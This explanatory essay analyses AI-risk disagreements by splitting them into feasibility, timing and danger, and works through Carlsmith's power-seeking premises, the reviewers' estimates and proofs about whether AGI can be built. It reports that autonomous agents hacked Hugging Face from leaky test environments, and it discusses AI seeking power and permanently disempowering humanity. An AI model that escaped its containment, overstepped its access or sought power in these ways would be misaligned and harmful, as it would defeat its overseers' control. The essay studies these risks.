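# Feasibility, timing and danger in disagreements about advanced AI

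## Feasibility, timing and danger as separate questions

The debate over the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) involves three questions of fact: feasibility (whether anyone can build AI of a given ability), timing (when such AI will exist) and danger (how much harm will follow once it does). A person can change their answer to one and keep the other two, but in public people tend to combine the answers into a single verdict of worried or not worried.

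In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). Several well-known computer scientists soon replied that they did not share his fear, and two of them gave quite different reasons.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, thinks the machine in question is nowhere near. Nobody knows how to create superintelligent AI, or even whether it is possible, according to Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, and making large language models (the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals) ever bigger will not be enough. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks control is a matter of competent engineering. Forlini (2026), in *AI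 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In July autonomous agents belonging to the company OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. LeCun blames leaky test environments for that and similar incidents, and calls them "totally preventable". (Newport is not relaxed about everything. He expects more "cyber mayhem" if the laboratories carry on as they are.)

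Different evidence would count against Newport and LeCun. Newport would have to reconsider if language models began to design clearly better successors without human researchers, a prospect he dismisses as an old futurist trope, or if scale alone kept closing gaps that he says need new inventions. Proof that nobody could control a superintelligence would not change his view, since he doubts that there will be one. LeCun's argument would be weaker if a well-built test environment failed to contain an AI, or if an agent pursued something nobody had asked for. The earlier arrival of advanced AI would not affect his argument.

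A critic who refuted LeCun on control would still have to answer his other arguments. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said in Seoul in October that today's AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress will come gradually across many fields, with no sudden leap to a superhuman machine.

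Newport and LeCun interpret the July hack the same way, so it does not help decide between their views. Newport calls the experiment behind it reckless, and LeCun calls the test environments "horribly designed". In an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine-learning pioneer also blames bad engineering.

### What a complete claim contains

Feasibility is whether anyone can build AI of a stated capability at all, either in principle or by a stated method. Timing is when AI of that capability will exist, given that someone can build it. Danger is how likely serious harm is, given that the AI exists. Each kind of claim has blanks, and until the speaker fills them nobody can properly disagree:

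- Feasibility: someone can build AI that does X, in principle or by method M.
- Timing: if so, the probability that AI that does X will exist by date D is p.
- Danger: if AI that does X exists, the probability that it will cause harm H to group G within T years is p.

Few public statements address feasibility, timing and danger together. *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Guarantees '0% Chance' AI Will End the World* (IBTimes UK, 2026) presents the remark as a reply to warnings of extinction by 2030. Somebody who expects lethal AI in 2045 could almost agree with Huang if he meant "by 2030", but would disagree completely if he meant "ever".

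Andrew Ng, who helped start the research team Google Brain, gave a more exact estimate in 2023. He told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a hundred years was about one in 10 million, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He specified the harm, the victim and the period, but not how capable he expected AI to become. The number might be small because Ng expects no sufficiently powerful AI in that period, or because he expects it and thinks it will be harmless. Each reading needs a different rebuttal.

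The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that regards AI as an extinction threat, addresses danger and timing separately. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. On timing, they were unwilling in 2025 to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

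People worried about AI also conflate these questions. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the outlook common among people who work on AI safety into separate claims: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and society will change radically very shortly after. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about the direction of change with a view about its speed and scale. A reader can agree with all three claims about direction while rejecting the predicted speed.

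### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but definitions differ beyond that core. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test gives equal weight to ten abilities from human psychometrics and leaves out physical skill and specialised economic know-how. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts using a much stricter definition, under which AGI is AI that is better at scientific and technical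 research than the best human scientists. One system can meet the first definition but not the last. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a term is contested when it can either apply or not apply to the same system depending on the definition, and that the youth of the science does not explain this disagreement.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in all relevant domains. Sinha describes how President Trump gave the word a second use at the United Nations in September 2026, when he proposed "super intelligence" as a name for frontier AI in general.

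An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes futures in which AI permanently disempowers humanity or a totalitarian regime becomes impossible to remove. It distinguishes these from catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery.

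P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often given without a date or a definition. Field cites estimates of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from LeCun. A conditional forecast is the probability of one event assuming another has happened, such as the chance of mass unemployment if AGI exists by 2035. Every danger claim in the form above is a conditional forecast, unlike most P(doom) estimates. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments.

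### Who holds which combination

Field put something close to the three questions to 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he invited. Only 27% agreed that existing methods of machine learning can produce AGI, 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. The second statement combines timing with a judgment about how much worry a distant event deserves. Field also found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% of the sample must have agreed with both this statement and the one that AGI is too far away to worry about. These experts may have had catastrophes from weaker AI in mind, but Field did not ask.

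Two other positions fit the scheme less neatly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but society to change slowly, because people and organisations take time to adapt. They therefore distinguish when a capability arrives from when its effects are felt. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the terms of the question, denying that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of existing or near-future technologies.

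| Can anyone build it? | When? | Dangerous once it exists? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Soon | Yes, extinction is the expected outcome | MIRI's researchers, in the account of Bensinger and colleagues |
| Yes | Soon | No | No full match. Jensen Huang gives the last answer, as Hong reports |
| Yes, but not with large language models | Gradually | No, given proper safety standards | Yann LeCun, as Dina and 박 report |
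| Yes | Late | Yes | Possibly a fifth or more of the experts who answered Field |
| Not by present methods | Far off, if ever | Yes | No full match. Newport gives the first two answers but places the harm in the pursuit |
| Yes, as a transformative technology | Capability quickly, effects slowly | Real risks, which call for resilience as well as safer models | Kapoor and colleagues |
| The question has no clear subject | No answer | No answer | Bender |

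"It" refers to different kinds of AI in different rows. Bensinger and Newport mean superintelligence, Field's respondents mean AI that outdoes the best scientists, and Kapoor means advanced AI in general, so some of the apparent disagreement between rows may arise only because they are about different things.

Opponents can also agree more than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues observe that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics believe superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle to its effects. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) draws a related distinction between the visible dispute over whether AGI would be a threat or a blessing and a less visible, more basic one over whether the world is heading for transformative AGI at all. People who think it isn't have little reason to join the first dispute, so public argument probably under-represents them.

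### How the answers depend on one another

Although one can multiply the three answers into a single probability of harm, each of them shifts with the others.

The most familiar link between these questions is time to prepare. Engineers with thirty years to study methods of control, and governments with thirty years to write rules, should face less danger from a given machine than those with three. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years, and that if they are right, much of the preparation the study describes may come too late. Kapoor and colleagues, who expect a very different future, agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. MIRI's claim also depends on timing, because it covers superintelligence that researchers build with roughly today's understanding, and not a machine that arrives after a real advance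 in understanding.

The value of the extra time depends on whether people can learn from failure. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument that humanity will have several distinct chances to stop a catastrophe, and finds it too weak to justify setting the risk aside. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his position, Yampolskiy objects that an existential failure allows no second chance, so a long record of recoverable mistakes in other technologies is no guide. If he is right, extra years help only to the extent that people can find the fault before anything goes wrong.

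Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depend on how it is defined. A large survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Sarma and colleagues summarise, gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap exists because full automation requires employers to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them. But even under a single definition, changing how the question is framed can shift the median by ten to fifteen years.

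A stricter definition probably also raises the danger. AI that outdoes the best scientists could do more damage than AI that equals a well-educated adult, so people who use the stricter definition will expect AI to arrive later and to be more dangerous when it does. Two people with identical beliefs about the world can therefore report different timelines (the probabilities a person assigns to possible arrival dates) and different levels of danger. Differences in definition do not explain all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

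Concern about the dangers of advanced AI can delay its development. Bensinger and colleagues want governments to respond aggressively enough to avert catastrophe, and 박 reports that concerns about control from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have prompted talk of slower development. A forecaster who predicts a late date may therefore expect technical problems or expect regulators to step in, and readers cannot tell which from the date alone.

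Newport argues that the expectation of superintelligence is a cause of danger even if superintelligence never comes. In his view, people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race to the most powerful technology ever care less about the damage they do along the way, and he blames that belief for the Hugging Face hack. His evidence is his reading of motives, based partly on talking to people connected to the companies, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding.

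Feasibility bears on danger because the evidence about an AI's danger depends on the method used to build it. If LeCun is right that capable AI has to come from a design other than the large language model, the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, is a weaker guide to how that AI would behave.

### Where values come in

The three questions are separate from questions of value, such as how bad an outcome would be or what people owe one another. People can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecasts but weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

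Predicting an outcome is easily confused with judging how bad it would be, because words like "catastrophe" contain a judgement. Grey and Segerie describe a future in which people live safely and comfortably but lose their sense of purpose, since machines do everything meaningful better than they can. Two people who agree on how likely this future is, but disagree about whether it belongs on the same list as extinction, will give different figures for P(doom) while expecting the same events.

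Judgments about danger also depend on whose suffering counts. In Field's survey, 57% of the experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare people should care about. Anyone who takes that view also has to consider AIs when specifying who might be harmed.

In at least one dispute about AI, differences in values mattered less than the heat of the argument would suggest. *Why They Disagree* compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of a more optimistic speaker and found that both treated human extinction as unacceptable and mostly agreed about current facts. They disagreed about whether anyone can guarantee control of AI and whether greater capability makes that control easier or harder.

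## How the three answers combine into one probability

Anyone who has given a timing answer and a danger answer for the same AI has already implied a total. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is the probability that the capability exists by then, multiplied by the probability of a catastrophe by then if it does:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(capability by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given the capability by 2100)

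P(capability by 2100) includes feasibility, because AI that nobody can build will not exist by any date. P(capability by 2100) = P(someone can build it) × P(it exists by 2100, given that someone can build it). An estimate of 15% might come from someone who is sure that the AI is possible but expects a long wait, or from someone who sees only a 15% chance that it is possible at all.

The formula assumes that the catastrophe requires the capability. If weaker AI could also cause it, for example by helping someone make a pandemic virus, the total needs another term: P(no capability by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given no capability). This term matters most to people who expect the capability to take a long time to arrive. Someone who gives the capability a 15% chance of arriving by 2100, and weaker AI a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe by then if it doesn't, has to add 85% × 2%, or 1.7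 percentage points.

### Danger that changes with the date

The danger figure in the simple product is an average over all the dates at which the AI might arrive. The fuller form takes the dates one at a time and adds up the results:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = sum, over every year t up to 2100, of P(capability arrives in year t) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given arrival in year t)

Danger may vary with the date because a later arrival leaves more time to prepare. A later arrival also leaves AI less time to cause a catastrophe by 2100, with only five years if it arrives in 2095.

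Suppose Clara thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI arrives before 2050, with a 40% danger if it does, and a 20% chance that it arrives between 2050 and 2100, with a 10% danger. Her total is 24% + 2% = 26%. If she gave only one figure for arrival by 2100 and one for the danger if it arrives, they would be 80% and 32.5%. Those figures are correct, but they don't show that she thinks early AI is four times as dangerous as late AI.

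In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Nate Soares of MIRI puts the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 77%. He attributes most of the remaining chance of survival to the possibility that humanity has more time than he expects. When asked about AGI arriving after 2070, he said he would give much better odds.

### Equal totals from opposite views

Ana is nearly sure that advanced AI will exist by 2100 and thinks it will probably be safe. Ben doubts that it will exist by then but thinks it would be very dangerous. Both report a 4.5% chance of catastrophe by 2100. If each keeps the same danger figure, their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2200 will differ.

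| | Capability exists | Catastrophe, given the capability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, by 2100 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Ben, by 2100 | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Ana, by 2200 | 95% | 5% | 4.75% |
| Ben, by 2200 | 80% | 30% | 24% |

Ana's total barely moves, because she had already counted nearly all the AI she expects. Ben's is more than five times as high as before. (Holding the danger figures fixed is a simplification. An extra century would also give the AI more time to do harm, so both totals should probably rise further.)

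The longer horizon also separates doubts about timing from doubts about feasibility. If Ben had said 15% because he thought such AI was probably impossible, his probability of arrival by 2200 would still be about 15%, and his total would still be 4.5%.

A longer horizon can also reduce disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which followed a debate between a worried group and a sceptical one, found that their disagreement was smaller over longer horizons. That can happen when a sceptic expects the same harm later, or when both groups are unsure about the distant future.

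### Dividing a disagreement between the factors

Because the total is a product, the ratio between two people's totals is the ratio of their arrival figures times the ratio of their danger figures. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(total ratio) = log(arrival ratio) + log(danger ratio)

We can compare the two forecasts by dividing Ben's figures by Ana's and taking natural logarithms. For 2100, the arrival part is log(15/90) = −1.79 and the danger part is log(30/5) = +1.79. These add up to zero, so Ben and Ana agree on the combined probability because their large disagreements about arrival and danger cancel. For 2200, the arrival part is only −0.17, while the danger part is still +1.79. The sum is 1.62, the logarithm of the ratio between Ben's 24% and Ana's 4.75%. Almost all of their disagreement about 2200 is therefore about danger.

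The logarithmic split can mislead when the danger depends on when AI arrives. Omar and Clara agree that AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and that the danger is 40% if it arrives before 2050 and 10% if it arrives between 2050 and 2100. But Omar puts only 10 of those 80 percentage points before 2050 and the other 70 after it. His total is therefore 4% + 7% = 11%, compared with Clara's 26%, and his average danger is 13.75%, compared with her 32.5%. The split attributes the whole gap between their totals to danger, although they disagree only about timing.

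Asking people how dangerous AI would be if it arrived at particular dates solves this problem. A variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a group's answers among its sources, has a related limit. If the people who expect AI early also tend to think it more dangerous, part of the spread cannot be attributed to timing or danger alone.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to combine separate probabilities into one is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones are true.

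- Timelines, 65%: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that makes and carries out plans, and that models what it would gain from power over people.
- Incentives, 80%: people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- Alignment difficulty, 40%: it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
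- High-impact failures, 65%: some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Disempowerment, 40%: this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- Catastrophe, 95%: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

The product of these probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to disaster that don't satisfy every premise, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He treats these numbers as rough. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

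The timelines premise, which Carlsmith puts at 65%, combines feasibility and timing. The remaining 35% covers AI that nobody can ever build, AI that is possible but too expensive, and AI that arrives after 2070, and Carlsmith does not say how much belongs to each. The other five premises multiply to 7.9%, which is only roughly his danger figure because incentives affect both whether anybody builds the AI and what happens afterwards. If incentives are counted towards arrival instead, the probability of arrival is 52% and the danger figure is 9.9%.

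### Where his reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the argument and supply their own numbers. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists these numbers in a table that now covers twelve reviewers. Ten gave a usable figure for each of the first five premises, and nine of those ten also gave one for the sixth.

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their medians from May 2023.

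The table below compares the reviewers' answers. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the logarithms of their figures, converted back into a factor. A spread of 2.0 means a typical reviewer was within about a factor of two of the group's centre. The philosopher David Thorstad gave far lower figures than anyone else for two premises, so the table shows the spread with and without him.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers' range | Spread, all ten | Spread without Thorstad | Superforecasters' median |
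|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 10% to 90% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 7.6 | 1.7 | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 4.8 | 1.7 | 5% |
| Catastrophe (nine reviewers) | 95% | 50% to 98% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40% |

The reviewers' estimates vary most for alignment difficulty, followed by disempowerment, but only because of Thorstad, who put these premises at 0.1% and 0.5% and reached an overall probability of 0.00002%. Without him, estimates vary most for timelines and high-impact failures, and in each case much of the spread comes from one reviewer who answered 10%. With so few reviewers, the ranking of individual premises is not very reliable.

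The comparison between arrival and danger as a whole is more robust. If we leave out Thorstad, include Soares (who merged several premises), and multiply each reviewer's probabilities for the premises after timelines into one danger figure, those figures run from about 1.4% for Ben Garfinkel to 90% for Soares, a factor of nearly 70. The timelines figures run from 10% to 90%, a factor of nine. These reviewers disagreed much more about what the AI would do than about whether anyone could build it by 2070. But Open Philanthropy chose them, so we can't treat them as representative of experts in general.

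Two of them gave answers close to Ana's and Ben's. An anonymous software engineer on an AI research team gave the timelines premise a probability of 90%, and the philosopher David Wallace gave it 10%. Their other answers imply a danger of about 2.5% for the engineer and 17% for Wallace, who left the last premise blank. Both reported a total probability of 2%.

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that the AI would be possible by 2070, and more inclined to think alignment difficult. But they put the overall probability of catastrophe at 1%, against his original 5%, because they thought failures were much less likely to become enormous and then irreversible. Part of the gap is about values. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave 95% and regards the premise as largely a matter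 of philosophy and ethics. If they had disagreed only on that premise, his total would be 2.4 times theirs.

The superforecasters also gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, half the chance they gave the kind of AI in Carlsmith's timelines premise. The two answers are compatible because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. Multiplying the 40% by a danger estimate meant for the other kind of AI would give a meaningless result.

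### The multiple-stage fallacy

Many people think that probabilities calculated this way are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, named the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy" in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied these to get a 2% chance of winning. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's method gave Trump a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

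Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so adding stages can push almost any combined probability towards zero.

The probability that a series of events all happen is exactly the product of their probabilities, provided that each probability assumes the earlier events have happened. Errors come from the numbers people put in, and a made-up case shows how large they can be. Suppose six stages towards disaster depend on one hidden fact, whether institutions are competent, and that competence and incompetence are equally likely. Each stage has a 90% chance of happening if institutions are incompetent and a 10% chance if they are competent. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of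 those gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about 27%, because anyone who sees the early stages happen should conclude that the institutions are probably incompetent. The correct figures to multiply are 50% for the first stage, 82% for the second, and about 90% for each of the rest.

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's report. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will get a combined probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for the three-step version in Carlsmith's appendix. Carlsmith's 5% falls between these, and Soares worries that it comes more from the method than from the evidence.

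Soares also objects that Carlsmith made catastrophe the outcome that needs everything to line up. One could instead say that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Chances of 50%, 75% and 60% would then leave humanity a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares offers these as an illustration and does not hold them.)

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in the report, and he answered the rest in replies to Soares. He thinks that some claims really do need many things to be true, such as the claim that a person will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. The skill is to find where an argument actually divides into separate claims. In his view, "AI will happen", "alignment is a real problem" and "we will fail to solve it" are separate claims, and reasonable people can have largely separate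 doubts about them. He also denies that survival strictly requires all three of Soares's conditions, since humanity might get through with less than 20 years, or with a mediocre research culture and an easy problem. But he made a partial concession and was considering a higher figure for disempowerment, because a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage is more likely to be one that loses control altogether.

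Refusing to break a claim into parts doesn't solve the problem, because it can hide how many things must be true, as Carlsmith argues in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had already been conditional, and that he would like to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy. One former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method all the time.

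*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes can cause the opposite error. If six independent routes to disaster each have a modest-looking 50% chance, the overall chance of disaster is 98%. The discussants in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* (2023) thought that Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism but did not want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism.

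The reviewers' estimates give a little evidence on whether multiplying the premises' probabilities produces too low a result. Garfinkel's multiplied to 0.4%, and in a comment on the reviews he wrote that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Daniel Kokotajlo's multiplied to about 44%, but he reported 65%, partly because of this objection. Soares got 77% from three steps and 69% from six.

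The superforecasters also fit the pattern, since their medians multiply to about 0.2% and their direct answer was 1%. This is weaker evidence, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products.

All four gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky and Soares predict, and they are large enough to matter, but they don't show that the direct estimate is better. Garfinkel allowed that the number of steps might have biased his total downwards, but also that the argument might need that many things to be true. Two factors are enough to separate timing from danger. Someone who gives each a 50% probability ends up at 25%, so the pull towards zero is much weaker than with six factors.

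### Factors that are themselves uncertain

People are often unsure what figure to put on a factor, and the way they average their uncertainty can change the total. *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) took the geometric mean of many simulated forecasts (found by averaging their logarithms) and reported a risk of about 1.6%. A commenter questioned whether the geometric mean gives the right probability. The essay's distribution put a 7.6% chance on a world where the risk is above 35%, and that possibility alone contributes more than 2.6 percentage points to the ordinary weighted average. Logarithms are useful for comparing two people's totals, but one person who is unsure between several levels of risk should take the ordinary weighted average.

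A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes dividing a judgment among certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 25%, which Lohn cites for a worried group, could come from someone whose shares are 25%, 75% and 0%, or from someone whose shares are 0.1%, 0.3% and 99.6%, who knows almost nothing and thinks the little evidence available favours safety three to one. New evidence should change the second person's estimate much more than the first's.

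## Whether experts think human-level AI can be built

People who call artificial general intelligence (AGI) impossible may mean any of three things:

- Impossible in principle: no machine could ever match people across most cognitive work.
- Out of reach of present methods: larger versions of today's systems won't do it, whatever other designs might do.
- Never practical: even if engineers could build it, it would be too expensive, slow or unreliable for many people to use.

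Anyone who thinks AGI is impossible in principle must also think that present methods can't produce it and that it won't be practical, but a person can hold either of those two views without thinking AGI is impossible. LeCun, for example, doubts that language models can reach AGI but doesn't doubt that machines in general can. An economist might expect language models to reach AGI in a laboratory but to cost too much to run for any employer to use them. Similarly, Concorde carried passengers faster than sound for 27 years, but supersonic travel did not become common.

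### Objections in principle

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory* (2026) sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they involve. A task is uncomputable if no program on any computer could do it, intractable if any program would take far too long, and unlearnable if no system could learn it from data. A model has too little representational capacity if its design can't express the solution, which is a reason to change the design. A category error applies a concept such as understanding to the wrong kind of thing.

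Some philosophers argue that the brain is not a machine of any kind, so no computer could reproduce it. Even if they are right, AGI might still be possible, because the usual definitions require only that a machine can do the work, whether or not it works like a brain. A panel of 24 researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence saw no intrinsic obstacle so far to robots and other embodied agents that match or exceed human performance (AAAI, 2025).

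### The intractability argument

The most developed case against the feasibility of human-level AI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argue that nobody could produce human-level AI from data about human behaviour in a realistic amount of time, whether with language models or with machine-learning methods that haven't been invented yet. They don't claim that it is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thinking may be a form of computation.

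They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to train an AI to behave like a person. Ingenia can collect examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, Ingenia may use any learning method, and a suitable program of manageable size definitely exists. The standard for success is also very low. Ingenia needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program for which

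P(the program's behaviour in a random situation is human-like) ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and "chance" is the share of possible behaviours that count as human-like. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours count, chance is 1%. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. To prove that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The solver receives strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. The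 solver has to find out which. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose some method solves Ingenia's problem quickly.
2. Give that method the labelled strings from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new strings. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because the guarantee leaves no other possibility. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would have found something better than chance.
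5. The method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such method exists.

(Like most results of this kind, Hirahara's depends on a version of P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.)

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call systems that seem to resemble one "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to expose the differences. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make and join the parts in a reasonable time, they could make the whole in a reasonable time too.

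### What the proof assumes

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in step 2. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour. The strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, so a method that works on human behaviour may fail on them. The contradiction appears only if Ingenia's method has to learn every such pattern. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that this is infeasible, but human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for example, has to follow the rules of chess.

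To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, which computers have done well since 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that a computer can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

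Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable under idealised conditions, with perfect data and a low standard, it must be harder still in the real world. This doesn't follow because, as Guerzhoy points out, they made the problem easier in those respects but possibly much harder in another, by allowing arbitrary patterns.

A defender could try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out complicated algorithms by hand, including some, such as cryptographic hash functions, whose outputs nobody can learn to predict from examples. But people need pen and paper for this because their working memory is small. The learning problem may become easy if the data include the written steps, and failing to learn the task without them is weak evidence about human-like intelligence. Guerzhoy thinks a successful proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow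 for inductive bias, a learning system's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Networks with a bias suited to images made the ImageNet task practical.

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues more sweepingly that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because the theory's results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. The proof also covers methods that use randomness, so only the point about solving every case applies here. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases people care about, which is close to Guerzhoy's point. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes AI as already providing most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain secure.

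Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. It doesn't show that anyone can build AGI, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a sound version of the proof would not affect most of the argument about danger, because the proof is about imitating people, and an AI could outperform every living scientist without behaving anything like one.

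### The AAAI survey on present methods

The AAAI panel also surveyed the association's community and received 475 responses. According to the report, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. About 20% of respondents were students. Overall, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

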